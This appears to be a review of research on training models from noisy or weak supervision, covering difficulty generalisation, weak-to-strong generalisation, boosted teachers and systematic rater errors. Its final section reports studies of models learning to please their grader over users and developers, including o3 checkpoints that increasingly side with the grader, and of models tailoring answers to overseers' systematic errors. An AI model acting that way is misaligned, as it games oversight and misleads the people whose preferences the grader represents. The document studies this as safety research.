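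Hase and colleagues then made the hard labels twice as noisy as the easy ones, which is plausible for specialist subjects. They cite evidence that people who have or are studying for PhDs get up to 40% of some physics questions wrong. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Easy data also usually did better when hard labels cost twice as much and the budget was fixed.

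The noise test used one dataset, one model and a simple classifier on the model's internal states, so the crossover at 10% is a rough guide at best. Easier examples also help less as the gap in difficulty grows. For college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) dispute the general claim. They ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, split each dataset into ten difficulty levels and trained seven models on one level at a time. Training helped mostly on neighbouring levels. On levels that were further away, whether easier or harder, accuracy sometimes fell below what it had been before training.

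The two studies measure difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues used the models' own failures, which they found were barely related to human measures. Overseers presumably make more mistakes on questions that people find hard, so the first study is more relevant to deciding when to avoid labels for hard questions. Questions that thousands of models fail probably include many with wrong answer keys, which could explain some of the poor results from training on the hardest level. Kordi and colleagues also retrained every parameter, sometimes on only about a hundred questions, which can itself damage a model. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that a model trained on easy tax questions will handle every hard one.

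Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed too. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a small model trained by reinforcement learning on the three easiest levels of a mathematics dataset solved 29.0% of level-4 problems, compared with 12.5% for one trained on all five levels. Pikus and colleagues found instead that the hardest prompts helped most. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that models learning from a teacher model did worse when trained on only very easy or only very hard questions than on a broad mixture.

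### Strong models with weak supervisors

Sometimes no reliable labels exist for the cases that matter. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They compared the small model's score with the score the larger model gets when trained on correct labels, and measured how much of that gap the larger model recovered using the small model's labels. If the small model scores 60%, and the larger model scores 75% with the small model's labels and 90% with correct ones, the larger model has recovered half the gap.

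On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that supervisor and GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On preference data for ChatGPT's reward model, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. The second result is more worrying because reward modeling is the closest of these tasks to real oversight.

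Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models when data is limited.

When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, however, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. No example had come up twice, so the fall can't be due to memorising examples. The student seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's errors afterwards. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

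Burns and colleagues had more success with an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the term raised the recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It does roughly the opposite of AdaBoost, because it reduces the influence of labels that the student confidently contradicts. It would also make the student's confident mistakes harder to correct.

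### Teachers built by bagging and boosting

A better supervisor should make a better student, and boosting is a standard way of improving a weak classifier. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* tried both bagging and boosting with small GPT-2 models as teachers, on questions from science exams. The baselines differ slightly because the two experiments were separate:

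| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Medium student | Large student | Largest student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, before bagging | 66.1% | 65.9% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| 17 bagged models | 68.9% | 67.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One model, before boosting | 68.5% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| Three models, AdaBoost | 68.6% | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.6% |

Bagging improved the teacher by almost three points, but the largest student did not improve. AdaBoost hardly changed the teacher, and all three students did slightly worse. The first boosted model had an accuracy of 68.5%, the second 63.8% and the third 52%, which is close to guessing.

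This looks like the problem Freund and Schapire expected, in which the weak learner loses its advantage as the weights move away from the original data. Wrong labels are probably not the main cause, since the teachers trained on the exam's own answers. The differences between students are small and come from a single dataset, so they are weak evidence about boosted teachers in general. But they suggest that a strong model is not automatically a good weak learner for AdaBoost.

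### What later work has found

Theoretical work offers several explanations for why a student can outperform its teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites work showing that a student gains when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger regularisation and early stopping as advantages that earlier explanations attributed to the student.

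Newer methods mostly try to ignore doubtful labels:

- *Trust Functions* (2026) learns when to trust the weak teacher, and warns that confident wrong labels can ruin training when the new cases differ from the old ones.
- In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model identifies the questions for which it needs weak labels at all.
- *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) retrains the student on the examples where it is most confident.

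These methods run against the habit of concentrating on failures. Like RobustBoost, they may also ignore correct labels on real failures.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a supervisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness. The student cannot represent some of the supervisor's errors, so it inherits only the rest. In one example, the supervisors have the same average squared error in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. For the tax company, a reviewer who makes many scattered mistakes may be a better teacher than one who makes fewer mistakes but always the same ones.

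Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data is not enough to determine which supervisor to trust. They construct two situations that look identical to the developer, but the best weights on the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and the reverse in the other. Comparing supervisors shows only how they differ, so it cannot reveal an error they all share. A modest number of correct labels is enough to solve the problem, and the number needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on the size of the student's representation. The proofs cover squared error and students that are linear in the labels, such as a simple model on frozen features, so they are only suggestive for fully trained networks.

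### Errors that follow a rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns those errors too. On this view, a more capable learner would not fix the problem, because it would fit the raters' actual behaviour more closely. Yudkowsky thought that perfectly maximising the resulting rewards would be fatal.

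The evidence that neural networks tolerate a great deal of label noise comes from cases where the errors are scattered, so it does not rebut the argument.

A better reply is that the supervisors' errors in the experiments by Burns and colleagues were not random either, yet the larger students copied fewer of them. A pretrained model may find the correct answer easier to learn than another system's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results could overstate how well the method works. Future models will probably understand human behaviour well, which would make human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's. The students had also seen human-level answers in pretraining, whereas nobody can supply superhuman ones. The question remains open, and the answer may differ from one error to the next.

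Selecting cases by disagreement makes regular errors more dangerous. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tax questions fall under a rule that has changed. The reviewers get all 50 wrong and the other 950 right, while the model is wrong on a random 2% of all the questions. The model and the reviewers then disagree on 49 of the 50 questions and on 19 of the others. Outdated verdicts make up 5% of all labels but 72% of the disagreements, and they all follow the old rule. Giving the disagreements more weight would quickly teach the model that rule. Polling more reviewers with the same training would not prevent this, but showing a few of the 68 cases to the lawyer probably would.

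### Models that learn to please the grader

A model could also learn to give whatever answer the grader will reward, which is more general than learning any particular mistake. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader is right, such a model behaves exactly like one that learned to answer correctly.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model is trying to please its grader or its users and developers. They trained a model on artificial documents stating that its grader prefers one thing and its users or developers another, then measured whose preference it followed. Without this conflict, the model's motive would be unclear. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the example of a model that learns its grader likes a certain style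 of code and starts writing in it. The model might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like the style as well.

Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often. This is one run of one model, and safety training might change the result, but it shows that more training against a grader can strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader over the people the grader is meant to represent.

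A model that can predict an overseer's verdict can tailor its answers to the overseer's systematic errors, even on questions that never appeared in training. Correcting labels removes the errors that someone has found, but training still rewards the model for exploiting the rest.
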